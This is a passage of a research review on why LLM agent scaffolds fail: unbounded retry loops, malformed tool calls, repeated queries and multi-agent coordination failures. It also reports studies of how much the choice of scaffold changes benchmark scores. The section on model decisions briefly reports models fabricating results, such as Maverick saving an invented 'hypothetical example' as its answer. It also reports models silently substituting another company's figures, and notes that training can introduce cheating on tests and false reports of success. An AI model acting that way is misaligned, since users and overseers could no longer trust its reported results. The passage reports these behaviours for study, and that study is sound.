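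Current models perform far better than that. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) traces the early part of the improvement on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of websites. The best agents' success rate rose from about 14% in 2023 to 61.7% roughly eighteen months later, compared with about 78% for people. The 61.7% result came from a specialised commercial scaffold. The 2023 agents still provide useful examples of what can go wrong, but their failure rates are no guide to current ones.

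### Faults in the scaffold's code

The clearest evidence on scaffold code comes from *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which searched 6,549 Python agent projects from GitHub, 33 million lines in all, for "infinite agentic loops". These are paths through a program that can keep calling models, tools or other agents without an effective limit.

Such loops are hard to see in source code because, in a typical agent framework (a library of ready-made scaffold parts), the developer registers tools in one place and routing rules in another, and the repetition arises only when the framework connects them. Hou and colleagues wrote a program that translates code for eight frameworks into a common form, builds a graph of what can trigger what, and finds cycles that reach a costly operation. It then checks whether a limit covers the whole cycle. For example, a cap on an inner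 agent's turns is not enough if an outer loop can keep restarting that agent.

The program found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 narrowed these to 74, and two of the researchers checked each one by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects. Three patterns made up 47 of the 68 findings (69.1%): unlimited retries (17), unlimited tool calls (16), and conversations between agents with no limit on turns (14). In 65 of the 68, the loop could run up large bills for model calls.

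One of the confirmed loops is in LiteRAG, a project whose planner keeps asking a model for a plan until it gets one it can use:

1. The program sets a flag called "success" to false and enters a loop that runs for as long as the flag is false.
2. It calls the model and asks for a plan.
3. It tries to parse the reply. If parsing fails, an error handler discards the error, the flag stays false, and the program returns to step 2.
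4. If parsing works but the program then rejects the plan, it sets the flag back to false and returns to step 2.
5. Only an accepted plan ends the loop. The program has no cap on attempts, no time limit and no token budget.

If each call yields an acceptable plan with probability *q*, independently of the others, the loop makes 1/*q* calls on average. That is about 1.1 calls when *q* is 0.9, so a developer could test this planner for weeks without noticing a problem. But repeated attempts at the same request are not independent. An unusual request may lead the model to the same malformed plan every time, in which case *q* is close to zero for that request and the loop could run for a very long time. A cap of five attempts would end such a request with a readable error, and it would rarely stop an ordinary one. With *q* at 0.9, five failures in a row would happen by chance once in 100,000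 requests.

A better model would raise *q* and make the unusual request rarer, but the loop would still have no limit. A virtual assistant that Nvidia published as a template for developers has the same problem. When the model returns an empty or malformed reply, the assistant adds a message asking for "a real output" and calls the model again, with no limit on retries. Each failure also lengthens the conversation, so each retry costs more than the last.

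Hou and colleagues identified these potential loops by reading code and did not observe runs, and the 47 projects are only 0.7% of those they examined. The true share is probably higher, because they found seven more cases when they checked alerts from two other detection methods, and they deliberately excluded agents that make no progress for reasons not visible in the code. Runaway agents do occur in practice. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 documented incidents from production systems, including runaway loops, exhausted budgets and unlimited retries.

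Popular frameworks offer limits on turns or iterations, but developers omit them, disable them or attach them to the wrong loop. Even a working limit only reduces the damage, because an agent stopped at its twentieth turn without an answer has still failed.

### Faults between scaffold and model

A scaffolded agent can fail because of errors in the text that the model sends to the scaffold or the scaffold sends to the model, even when the program and the model's reasoning are otherwise sound.

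Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, describes an agent running IBM's model Granite 4 Small that had to create a directory and two empty files. The model chose the right tool and the right path but left out the request's final closing brace. The scaffold returned an error message that said it had found no valid tool call and suggested checking that the JSON was valid and to "escape necessary characters", though nothing in the request needed escaping. In 19 further attempts, the model tried different escaping and at one point switched to the wrong tool, but it never added the brace. The run then hit the limit of 20 rounds. A better-trained model would probably have spotted the missing brace, and this model might have succeeded if the scaffold had identified the error or added the brace itself.

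Formatting errors can make an agent fail on questions its model could answer. *MASLab* (2025), a study of many multi-agent methods in one codebase, tested the AgentVerse framework with Qwen-2.5-14B, a fairly small model. AgentVerse begins by asking the model to list a set number of agents in a fixed format. When the model got the format wrong, the system produced no answer. Such errors made up about 22% of failures on a set of graduate-level science questions, 53% on a broad test of knowledge and 57% on a set of mathematics problems. The share would presumably be much smaller for a current model trained heavily in tool use, although dedicated tool-calling formats do not remove the problem by themselves. Albayaydh and colleagues report that, in one category of a leading test of tool calls, models in their special tool-calling mode made the wrong number of calls in about 77.5 cases on average,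 compared with 21 for models with ordinary prompts.

Sometimes a scaffold enforces a rule that is missing from the model's instructions. Roig's scaffold accepted only one tool call per round, but a software update had accidentally deleted the sentence telling the models so. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick habitually makes several calls at once, so it repeatedly broke the rule. It usually adapted after one or two error messages, but lost a few rounds in the process.

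An agent can also misunderstand a tool's output and keep repeating a call that has already succeeded. *Our AI Agent Executed the Same Successful SQL Query 254 Times* (Catovic, 2026) reports a case from Funnel, a company whose internal agent answers questions from business data. Funnel randomly assigned each new task to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, or to Claude Opus 4.8. GLM took 7.8 seconds per call against Opus's 18.1, but it averaged 19 tool calls per task against Opus's 11 and took 14% longer to finish. In two runs, GLM executed the same successful database query 113 and 254 times. Catovic traces one of these runs to a tool that showed only the first 20 rows of a result, which led GLM to repeat the query to try to get the rest. Because every call succeeded, a scaffold that checked only for errors would not have detected the problem.

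The team also found faults in its own scaffold. Saved instructions mentioned tables and fields that did not exist, tool descriptions were ambiguous, and nothing detected repeated calls. Opus worked around most of these faults. Catovic concludes that scaffolds matter as much as the model's intelligence, but the experiment kept the scaffold fixed and varied the model, so it mainly shows how well a stronger model can work despite a faulty scaffold. To measure the scaffold's effect, Funnel would have had to repair it and run GLM-5.2 again on comparable tasks. Catovic says only that GLM-5.2 now works well and that the company has since moved to GLM-5.3. There are also no figures for how many answers were correct, so the fact that Opus made fewer calls doesn't quite prove that it did better work.

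The case shows that one failure can have several sufficient remedies. A counter for repeated calls would have stopped the run. A label such as "rows 1–20 of 3,000", with a way to request the next page, would probably have prevented the failure, and so would a model that inferred from the second identical result that repeating the call would not help. The counter is the most dependable remedy because it works with any model, but it is the only one that leaves the user without the data.

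Lost history can also be the fault of either the scaffold or the model. Bi and colleagues distinguish insufficient context, where essential information is missing from the model's input, from a context miss, where the model overlooks information that is present. Compaction can cause insufficient context, and the remedy is a better summary. As an example of a context miss, Albayaydh and colleagues cite tests of web agents that succeeded on 40–50% of tasks in short sessions but on fewer than 10% when the same tasks came inside a long history. The relevant text was still within the context window, but the agents lost track of their goal and fell into repetitive loops. The remedy for a context miss is a better model, or a scaffold that repeats the goal at intervals.

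### Faults in the model's decisions

Roig read 900 trajectories to study how models themselves go wrong, 30 for each of three models on each of ten office-style tasks. The models were Granite 4 Small (32 billion weights), Llama 4 Maverick (400 billion) and DeepSeek V3.1 (671 billion). Each model had 29 tools and at most 20 rounds. Roig had first tried using other language models to analyse the trajectories, but gave up because their accounts sounded plausible and often did not hold up when checked.

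Four patterns recurred across the models.

The most common failure was acting on guesses without checking them first. When asked about orders in a database, Granite would query a table called "orders" when the real name was "enterprise_orders", then guess the column names, although it had a tool that could list them all. Models also guessed the values inside columns. If a model searches for region "SW" in a table that uses another code, the query returns zero, which can be mistaken for a correct answer.

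Models also made errors by being overly helpful. When a question concerned a company that was not in the database, the correct answer was zero, but DeepSeek and Maverick sometimes reported figures for a company with a similar name. DeepSeek often mentioned the substitution in its reasoning, but the output file contained only the number. Albayaydh and colleagues describe a related failure in other tests, where models that lacked a required detail invented a plausible one instead of asking the user.

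Irrelevant data misled all three models. In one task, they had to calculate total revenue, which was the sum of a column of order amounts. The database also held a table of product prices, and models repeatedly multiplied the price by the order amount, apparently because the price was there.

The remaining pattern was a breakdown during long or difficult work. Models that copied a whole data file into their code, or that had been debugging for many rounds, sometimes began to repeat fragments of text endlessly. This happened in 14 of Maverick's 28 failures on the hardest spreadsheet task. In another run, Maverick could not get its code to work, so it made up a "hypothetical example" with 100 customers and an average age of 35.5 and saved those figures as the result.

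The number of successes in 30 attempts shows how unevenly the models coped:

| Task | Granite 4 Small | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One data file, two questions | 0 | 22 | 30 |
| Four data files, six questions | 1 | 2 | 20 |
| Database, one question | 13 | 28 | 30 |
| Database, six questions, some about missing companies | 5 | 13 | 14 |
| Database with irrelevant tables, one question | 19 | 19 | 20 |

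Roig argues that recovering from errors predicts success better than getting things right the first time. In 21 of its 22 successes on the single data file, Maverick first guessed a column name wrongly and got an average age of 0.0. It then read the output, identified the figure as impossible, looked at the column headings and corrected the code. DeepSeek V3.1 recovered from errors more consistently than the other models, which Roig attributes to reinforcement learning after the main training. The evidence is that the older DeepSeek V3, which has the same architecture and size, scored 59.4% on the full set of 19 tasks, while V3.1 scored 92.2%.

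That comparison is good evidence that something other than size made the difference, and further training is by far the most likely explanation. It is weak evidence for RL in particular, because DeepSeek could have changed its data, supervised fine-tuning and RL all at once, and Roig concedes that undisclosed training methods make it impossible to trace a behaviour to any one of them. The 900 trajectories also include none from V3, so they can't establish whether checking and recovery are what changed between the versions. V3.1 might have gained many of its points from something simpler, such as fewer malformed calls.

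The last two rows of the table also show the limits of what the training achieved. DeepSeek was far ahead of Maverick on the data files but hardly better where the difficulty was a missing company or an irrelevant table. Adding a few words to the prompt helped more. Instructions to examine the database's structure first and to answer zero for a missing company raised DeepSeek's success rate over eight rounds of testing from 53% to 87.5%. On the single database question, an instruction to look at the structure first raised Granite's successes from 13 in 30 to 30 in 30. So training could remove faults in a model's decisions, but sometimes a change to the prompt could too. Prompting works only for mistakes that the developer has foreseen, and DeepSeek's remaining errors mostly concerned missing order statuses, which the hint had not mentioned.

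All three models date from 2025 and ran without extended reasoning. Current models surely make many of these mistakes less often, but training can also introduce other faults, such as cheating on tests and falsely reporting success.

### Several agents together

When a scaffold divides a task among several agents, each with its own role and conversation, any of them can have any of the faults described so far. They can also fail to tell each other what they know. The best-known classification of these failures is MAST, which Cemri and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2025. They derived 14 failure modes by reading trajectories from seven multi-agent frameworks. The annotators agreed closely (Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). The team then used a language model to annotate more trajectories, which brought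 the collection to 1,642.

The 14 modes fall into three groups. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* gives the shares from the earlier analysis of some 200 trajectories:

| Group | Share of failures | Typical case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Specification | 41.77% | A prompt leaves an agent's role or task unclear |
| Misalignment between agents | 36.94% | One agent ignores or never receives what another has found |
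| Verification | 21.30% | Nobody checks the result properly before the run ends |

These are shares of the failures that the annotators recorded, and they don't show how often the systems failed or which fault was decisive. An agent may ignore a colleague's message in a run that would have failed anyway, or in one that succeeds. Bi and colleagues point out that strong agents often repair early errors, so the first mistake in a trajectory may not have affected the outcome. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) presents a newer taxonomy confined to communication, but its corpus consists of runs with wrong answers, so it doesn't show how common the same behaviour is in runs with right answers.

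Some failures seem to come from how the agents are arranged. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of agents forecast the outcomes of prediction markets. When agents criticised each other's forecasts, one that had been right gave in to a mistaken majority. When they worked in sequence, the later agents turned weak evidence into a confident probability because none of them checked what they had received. A group told to reach consensus drifted to the midpoint of its members' views, a failure that doesn't fit any single mode in the MAST taxonomy well. The paper suggests that a designer could predict which failure to expect from the arrangement alone, which is sensible but based on only three cases.

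Cemri and colleagues concluded from their taxonomy that better base models will not be enough to make multi-agent systems reliable, because so many failures come from how people design them. Their attempted fixes give this some support. They kept the same model but wrote clearer role descriptions and reorganised how the agents work together. On one set of programming tasks, this raised the success rate of ChatDev, a framework that imitates a software company, by about 15 percentage points. ChatDev still failed more than half of the tasks, and the researchers took this to mean that the remaining failures need deeper changes to the design.

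The experiment shows that design matters, but it doesn't show whether better models would also help, because it didn't run the old design with a stronger model. The group names are also misleading. The specification and system design group includes agents that repeat finished steps or don't recognise when to stop, but the model makes those decisions, and training might well improve them. Results from single agents also suggest that better models help. DeepSeek V3.1 scored 33 points higher than V3 in the same scaffold, and Claude Opus 4.8 worked around most of the faults that Funnel found in its own system. The conclusion therefore looks too strong as a claim about all 14 modes.

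Two kinds of failure come from the scaffold, and a stronger model alone does not fix them. The first is a loop with no limit, which stays unlimited whichever model runs in it. The second occurs when one agent discovers a fact and does not pass it on, so another agent cannot reason from it. A stronger model may ask for the fact, but only if the scaffold gives it a way to ask. A single agent does not have this second problem, because everything it finds goes into one conversation. In machine-learning work, some multi-agent designs have brought no gain to offset the problem.

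## How much does changing the scaffold change what a model achieves?

A missing retry limit or a malformed tool call can ruin a run, but developers usually choose between scaffolds that basically work, and researchers disagree about how much that choice matters. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that on long tasks the scaffold often matters more than the choice among models of similar strength. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) found that replacing one popular coding scaffold with another changed about as many results as running the same scaffold twice. Both teams drew their main tasks from SWE-bench Verified and published five months apart.

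### The scaffold as a controller

Zhang and colleagues base their argument on control theory, the study of systems that use feedback to stay on course. In their argument, the scaffold regulates the model as a thermostat regulates a heater. At step *t*, an agent is in a state *s*<sub>*t*</sub>, which includes the conversation so far and any stored memory. The scaffold builds a context *c*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) from this state. The model receives only this context and chooses an action *a*<sub>*t*</sub> with probability π<sub>θ</sub>(*a*<sub>*t*</sub> | *c*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>)). The scaffold then carries out the action, collects the result and produces the next state.

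They name three quantities that determine whether a long run stays on course, and attribute all three to the scaffold:

- Stability: the agent should not, on average, move away from its goal. If *V*(*s*) is the distance between state *s* and the states consistent with the goal, a stable run has E[*V*(*s*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) | *s*<sub>*t*</sub>] ≤ *V*(*s*<sub>*t*</sub>) at every step.
- Context drift: the distance between the present contents of the context window and the original task. The formula is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.
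- Control lag: the number of steps between the scaffold's detection of a problem and the arrival of a correction at the model.

They argue that a better model makes fewer mistakes, but that the scaffold determines how the system responds to a mistake, and this response "does not improve when the model is upgraded".

The argument also has a statistical form. Let *B*(*M*, *H*) be the score of model *M* in scaffold *H*. Across a set of models and scaffolds, the variance of the scores splits exactly into three parts:

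Var(*B*) = Var<sub>*M*</sub>(E<sub>*H*</sub>[*B*]) + Var<sub>*H*</sub>(E<sub>*M*</sub>[*B*]) + interaction

The variance in scores has three parts: the variance of the models' average scores, the variance of the scaffolds' average scores, and the remainder, called the interaction, which is large when a scaffold helps some models and hurts others. Zhang and colleagues expect the scaffold and interaction parts together to be larger than the model part when the tasks are long and the models are comparable. They say an experiment under those conditions would refute this if scores varied more across models than across scaffolds.

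Their own experiment tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs of each combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries, summaries of old steps or output checks. The improved one added summaries, retrieval of relevant earlier steps, shorter tool descriptions and retries. The full one also checked each step, detected repeated actions and could return the agent to an earlier state.

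| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, compared with 2.5 to 5 points for changing the model within a scaffold. The average variance across scaffolds was 7.8 times the average variance across models. The order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds.

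The factor of 7.8 depends heavily on which models and scaffolds were compared. Zhang and colleagues picked models whose scores on a coding leaderboard were within one point of each other, and they designed the scaffolds to differ in the features that are important in their theory. Without the deliberately minimal scaffold, the ratio falls to about 3.4. That still favours their thesis, but the experiment also limited every agent to 50 steps and every reply to 4,096 tokens. In their logs, agents in the minimal scaffold often ran out of steps, and the step limit gives a big advantage to any scaffold that saves steps.

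Results from other scaffolds suggest that these three scaffolds all held their models back. Liu and Han allowed 300 steps per task and ran nearly the whole benchmark. In their first runs, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a fairly small open-weight model, solved 63% to 68% of the tasks they ran, depending on the scaffold. GPT-5.4's best score in the grid was 63.5%.

### Does the scaffold alone keep a run on course?

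The control argument is right that some feedback has to come from outside, because a model that receives no results cannot correct its course. But a hundred-line loop already supplies that feedback by returning the output of each command. The outcome then depends on the model too, because the next state in the stability condition depends on the action, which the model chooses. Two models in the same scaffold can read the same error message, and one may fix the fault while the other repeats it. Roig's trajectories contain both cases. Granite never added its missing brace, while Maverick noticed an impossible average and corrected its code.

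Agents often recover from failed tool calls. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) used language models to search 1,634 agent transcripts from three benchmarks for particular behaviours. On two of the benchmarks, almost every run contained at least one failed tool call, including the runs that succeeded. Agents that repaired an error during a run were between 1.5 and 4 times as likely to solve the task. This is only a correlation, and errors may be easier to repair on easy tasks, but it suggests that the model plays some part in recovery.

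Scaffolds may still help agents recover from tool errors. In Starace's experiment on GAIA, agents that met a tool error on a Level 2 question (the harder of the two levels tested) then answered correctly in 38% of attempts with the ReAct loop, 51% when the model first wrote a plan, and 57% with the Planner-Actor-Rater scaffold. However, the ReAct agents also had different tools, so the difference may not come from the extra structure.

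Context drift is a doubtful sign of trouble, because an agent that reads the relevant source files is making progress even as the contents of its window move far from the original request. A more practical test is how well agents perform when the scaffold hardly manages the context. Mini-SWE-agent shortens any single output over 10,000 characters but otherwise lets the history grow until it no longer fits. In Liu and Han's experiment, it performed about as well as Claude Code, which compacts automatically.

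The lack of compaction did cause problems for one model. With Qwen3.8-27B, mini-SWE-agent overflowed the context window on 11 of 45 hard tasks, while Claude Code and OpenCode lost at most one task each that way. But the other two scaffolds together solved only 3 of those 11 tasks, so most of the overflows came on tasks the model was failing anyway. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash and HY4-Preview never overflowed the window in their first runs on the same tasks.

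The result is different when the context window is smaller. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which a context-management package nearly doubled a small model's score in a 20,000-token window. So a scaffold has to manage the context when the work doesn't fit in the window, but it isn't the only thing that can keep a long run on course.

### Large gaps on public leaderboards

The largest scaffold effects were measured on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which Kapoor and colleagues set up to run the same models in several scaffolds on nine benchmarks. One is a generalist scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. The others are specialist scaffolds, each built for a particular kind of task.

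Zhang and colleagues report HAL's results on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold. GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%, and the gap for o4-mini was nearly 48 points. A 34-point gap is 17 of the 50 tasks, which chance cannot plausibly explain. But this compares a scaffold designed for repairing code repositories with a general-purpose one.

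Kapoor and colleagues found that a specialist scaffold beat a generalist one in 11 of 12 comparisons on SWE-bench Verified Mini and in 9 of 12 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers. The generalist cost less in 20 of the 24 comparisons. On a web-navigation benchmark with two specialist scaffolds, Claude models scored higher with Browser-Use than with SeeAct, while the reverse was true for OpenAI's models.

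In about 40% of failed tasks on three HAL benchmarks, agents met an obstacle in the scaffold or the test environment, such as a crashing browser, an unavailable file or a missing software import. Some of the failures on HAL had little to do with how well a scaffold organises the work. For example, a scaffold can lose many points because it lacks a library, and installing the library would recover them.

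Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used HAL's data on 18 models to compare the influence of scaffolds and models. They converted each accuracy *a* to log(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a regression that predicted this value from the benchmark and the logarithm of the price of the run. These two variables accounted for roughly half of the variation after a penalty for the number of variables (adjusted *R*<sup>2</sup> = 0.519). Adding the identity of the scaffold improved the fit more than adding the identity of the model instead.

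This supports Gundlach and colleagues' claim about performance at a given price, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy alone. Price depends partly on the model. At the time of the HAL study, Claude Opus 4.1 cost $15 per million input tokens and Gemini 2.0 Flash cost $0.10. A regression that includes price first can therefore attribute some of the differences between models to price. Scaffolds also affect price because they change how many tokens an agent uses, so the overall bias could be in either direction.

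Most of the specialist scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, so the scaffold variable mostly measures how much each one's performance differs from that of HAL's generalist scaffold. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that their results are relative to this baseline, and that many scaffolds would look far better against a baseline without tools.

Their analysis of rankings avoids the problem with price. On GAIA, any two models had only about a 58% chance of keeping their order when moved from the generalist scaffold to a specialist one, where 50% would mean the two rankings were unrelated. On CORE-Bench Hard, models that did well in the specialist CORE-Agent scaffold tended to rank low in Claude Code. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the ranking stayed mostly the same. A ranking from one scaffold can therefore be a poor guide to the ranking in another, at least when the scaffolds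 differ this much.

### A pre-registered comparison on GAIA

Starace's experiment is better controlled than a leaderboard. Starace published the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, then ran five models in three scaffolds on the same 139 GAIA questions, with three attempts at each. The main prediction was that changing the scaffold would change at least one model's score by 10 points or more. Starace also expected the strongest models to depend less on the scaffold than the others.

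The first prediction held. On the 86 Level 2 questions, the scores were:

| Model | ReAct | Planner-Actor-Rater | Plan first, then act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 50.7% | 24.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 74.4% | 71.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 83.7% | 82.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 75.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 77.9% | 82.2% |

Opus, the most capable of the three Anthropic models, had the largest gap between its best and worst scaffold, at 28 points, contrary to the prediction that stronger models would be less affected by the scaffold. On the easier Level 1 questions, the gap did shrink as capability rose, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. Starace suggests that a poor scaffold may waste more of a capable model's ability when the task is hard, or that Opus may have been so close to its maximum score on the easy questions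 that changing the scaffold could make little difference.

The table leaves out 314 attempts, all in the two more structured scaffolds, that ended because Anthropic's interface returned an error code its own software library could not read. Counting them as failures shrinks Opus's gap on Level 2 from 28 points to 14. The true effect is probably nearer 28, since many of the lost attempts would have succeeded, but they may also have been on harder questions than the rest.

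A more serious problem is that the agents had different tools. Starace had planned to give every scaffold the same ones, but the ReAct agents kept those that came with the standard software. They had a web browser to operate step by step, while the other agents had a search tool and a text editor. Opus's gain from switching from ReAct to another scaffold therefore combines the effects of better tools and of extra planning and review, which the data can't separate.

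The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so tools can't explain the differences between their scores. On Level 2, those scores were only 1.3 points apart for Opus and 3.5 points apart for Sonnet. Haiku scored 26 points higher with a planner, actor and rater than with a plan fixed at the start, while Gemini scored 11 points higher with the fixed plan. These results are good evidence that the structure of the loop can matter a great deal for some models, and that a structure that helps one model can harm another. A formal test of whether the scaffold's effect varied by model gave *p* < 0.0001.

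Starace turned off extended reasoning for all five models to control costs. A separate planning stage might add less to a model that already reasons through the problem before it acts.

### Reruns as a yardstick

Most comparisons of scaffolds run each combination only once, so ordinary variation between runs can be mistaken for an effect of the scaffold. Liu and Han therefore repeated runs with nothing changed to check whether changing the scaffold affected results more than rerunning the same setup did.

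The experiment covered three scaffolds (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and seven models. The hard set was the 45 SWE-bench Verified tasks that human annotators had expected to take more than an hour. Four of the models also attempted the 447 remaining tasks that worked in the experimental setup. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with web access the DeepSeek and Qwen models had fetched the published fix in 71% of attempts.

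The first three results columns show the number of hard tasks solved in each run, and the last three show the share solved in the larger set.

| Model | OpenCode, hard | mini-SWE-agent, hard | Claude Code, hard | OpenCode, larger | mini-SWE-agent, larger | Claude Code, larger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 66.6% | 71.5%, 70.3% | 69.7% |
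| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 | 17, 18 | 19, 20 | 70.1% | 79.3% | 78.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 | – | – | – |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 | – | – | – |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 | – | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 82.9%, 84.3% | 82.7%, 80.9% | 82.7%, 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 93.4% | 93.1% | 95.1% |

No scaffold was clearly better across the models. On the larger set, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the hard set, scaffolds differed by 0.4 to 1.5 points on average, and chance could explain all of these differences.

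Liu and Han also counted the tasks whose outcome differed between two runs. On the hard set, the median share was 13% for reruns with the same model and scaffold, 13% when the scaffold changed, and 26% when the model changed. The overlap between the files that the agents edited followed the same pattern. On a scale where 1 means identical sets of files, it was 0.80 for two runs of one model in the same scaffold, 0.79 for one model in different scaffolds, and 0.74 for two different models.

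Finding that outcomes change as often between runs in the same scaffold as between runs in different scaffolds is weaker evidence than it seems that the scaffold makes no difference. Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* in one scaffold and *q* in another. Two runs in different scaffolds disagree with probability *p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*). Two runs in the same scaffold disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*) or 2*q*(1 − *q*), which average to *p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*). The first probability exceeds this average by (*p* − *q*)<sup>2</sup>, so a gap of 0.1 between *p* and *q* raises the disagreement rate by only 0.01.

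A scaffold that raised the chance of success by 14 points on every task would change the outcome on only an extra 2% of tasks compared with a rerun. If it instead turned 14% of the tasks from certain failures into certain successes, it would change the outcome on an extra 14%. The equal rates count against the idea that each scaffold has a sizeable group of tasks that only it can solve, but they provide little evidence about small improvements spread over many tasks, for which the average scores are better evidence.

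The average scores have limited precision too, especially on the hard set. Two runs on that set have different outcomes on about 6 of the 45 tasks, and only those tasks can show that one scaffold is better. Even if all six favoured the same scaffold, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 3% of the time (2 × (½)<sup>6</sup>), only just below the usual 5% threshold. Liu and Han calculate that they would miss a true difference of 13 points on the hard set about half the time. On the larger set, they could reliably detect a difference of about 5 points for a single model.

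Changing the scaffold had a clear effect in some cases. On the larger set, Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 points lower with OpenCode than with Claude Code, and 9 points lower than with mini-SWE-agent. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 14 points higher with OpenCode than with mini-SWE-agent on the hard set, but less than 2 points higher on the larger set, so the effect depended on the tasks as well as the model.

The most likely cause of OpenCode's deficit is its limit on the length of a single reply. When Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit, Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode ended the run. OpenCode ended 34 runs this way, and 33 of them failed. Liu and Han tested two fixes. Raising the limit increased successes on the affected tasks from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's prompt to continue raised the success rate on 41 failed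 tasks from 58.5% to 63.4%, which could easily be due to chance.

The second test shows why reruns matter. OpenCode had failed all 41 tasks the first time, but when Liu and Han reran it unchanged, it succeeded in 58.5% of attempts. Without this comparison, the request to continue would have appeared to fix nearly two thirds of the failures.

Single runs also misled in the other direction. In the first run of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the larger set, all three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant gap. Over both runs, the gap was 1.8 points and not significant.

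Changes inside a scaffold had equally uneven effects. Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard tasks in the normal version of Claude Code. It solved between 34 and 37 when Claude Code had no file-editing tools, had no command line, or was a release from a year earlier. But when Liu and Han turned off reasoning in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the model lost 11 points in mini-SWE-agent and had no measurable loss in the other two scaffolds.

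Costs varied more than scores. GLM-5.3-Flash cost three to four times as much per task in Claude Code as in OpenCode, but did not solve detectably more tasks. For Claude Opus 5.5 on the same tasks, the costs of the cheapest and most expensive scaffolds were within 10% of each other. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool definitions with every model call, compared with 7,000 for OpenCode and 800 for mini-SWE-agent. But the number of steps can affect total token use more than the length of the instructions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash took 141 steps per task in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code. Since each step resends the growing history, it used the most tokens in mini-SWE-agent.

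Two other benchmarks, run only with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave similar results. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, Liu and Han ruled out a difference of more than 2 points between scaffolds. On 150 data-analysis questions, Claude Code came first in one run and last in the next.

### Why the studies disagree

The most extreme effect in this literature comes from a faulty connection between scaffold and benchmark. Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Claw-SWE-Bench*, tested OpenClaw, a general-purpose assistant, on 350 coding tasks with the model GLM 5.1. With a minimal adapter, the code that links a scaffold to the test, it solved 19.3% of the tasks. With the full adapter it solved 71.2%. (Liu and Han quote 19.1% and 73.4%, from an earlier version of the paper.)

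The model and the scaffold's loop were the same in both cases. Answers to this kind of benchmark must be submitted as patches, which are files listing the exact changes to the code. With the minimal adapter, the scoring program could not apply 69.1% of the patches. The full adapter collects the changes directly from the edited files, and fewer than 1.5% of its patches could not be applied. Among the patches that could be applied, about 62% were correct with the minimal adapter and about 72% with the full one. Most of the 52-point gap therefore comes from patches that the scoring program could not apply.

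Scaffolds still perform differently even with good adapters. Zheng and colleagues also compared seven general-purpose scaffolds, each with a full adapter, averaging scores over three runs. With GLM 5.1, the scores ranged from 62.9% for GenericAgent to 73.1% for Hermes Agent. With the weaker Qwen 3.6-flash, the same two scaffolds scored 38.5% and 62.8%. Gaps of 10 and 24 points on 350 tasks are much too large to be due to chance. They may partly reflect how much work each scaffold allows or encourages, since the GLM 5.1 tasks cost $86 to run with GenericAgent and $389 with Hermes Agent.

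These results limit how far Liu and Han's findings extend. Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode are mature coding agents and may no longer have the weaknesses that greatly lowered other scaffolds' scores. A developer choosing among these three can expect similar scores in most cases, but one who adapts a general assistant to coding or writes a new scaffold could lose many more points.

Zhang and colleagues ran each of their nine combinations twice, and the two scores never differed by more than one point. If a rerun changes the outcome of 7 to 13 tasks in every 100, as in many of Liu and Han's comparisons, the two scores should typically differ by two or three points. Such close agreement in all nine cases is surprising, and is a good reason for another team to repeat the experiment.

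Another source of disagreement is the choice of models. The variance formula of Zhang and colleagues can be applied to the published scores of all three experiments, and it gives very different shares:

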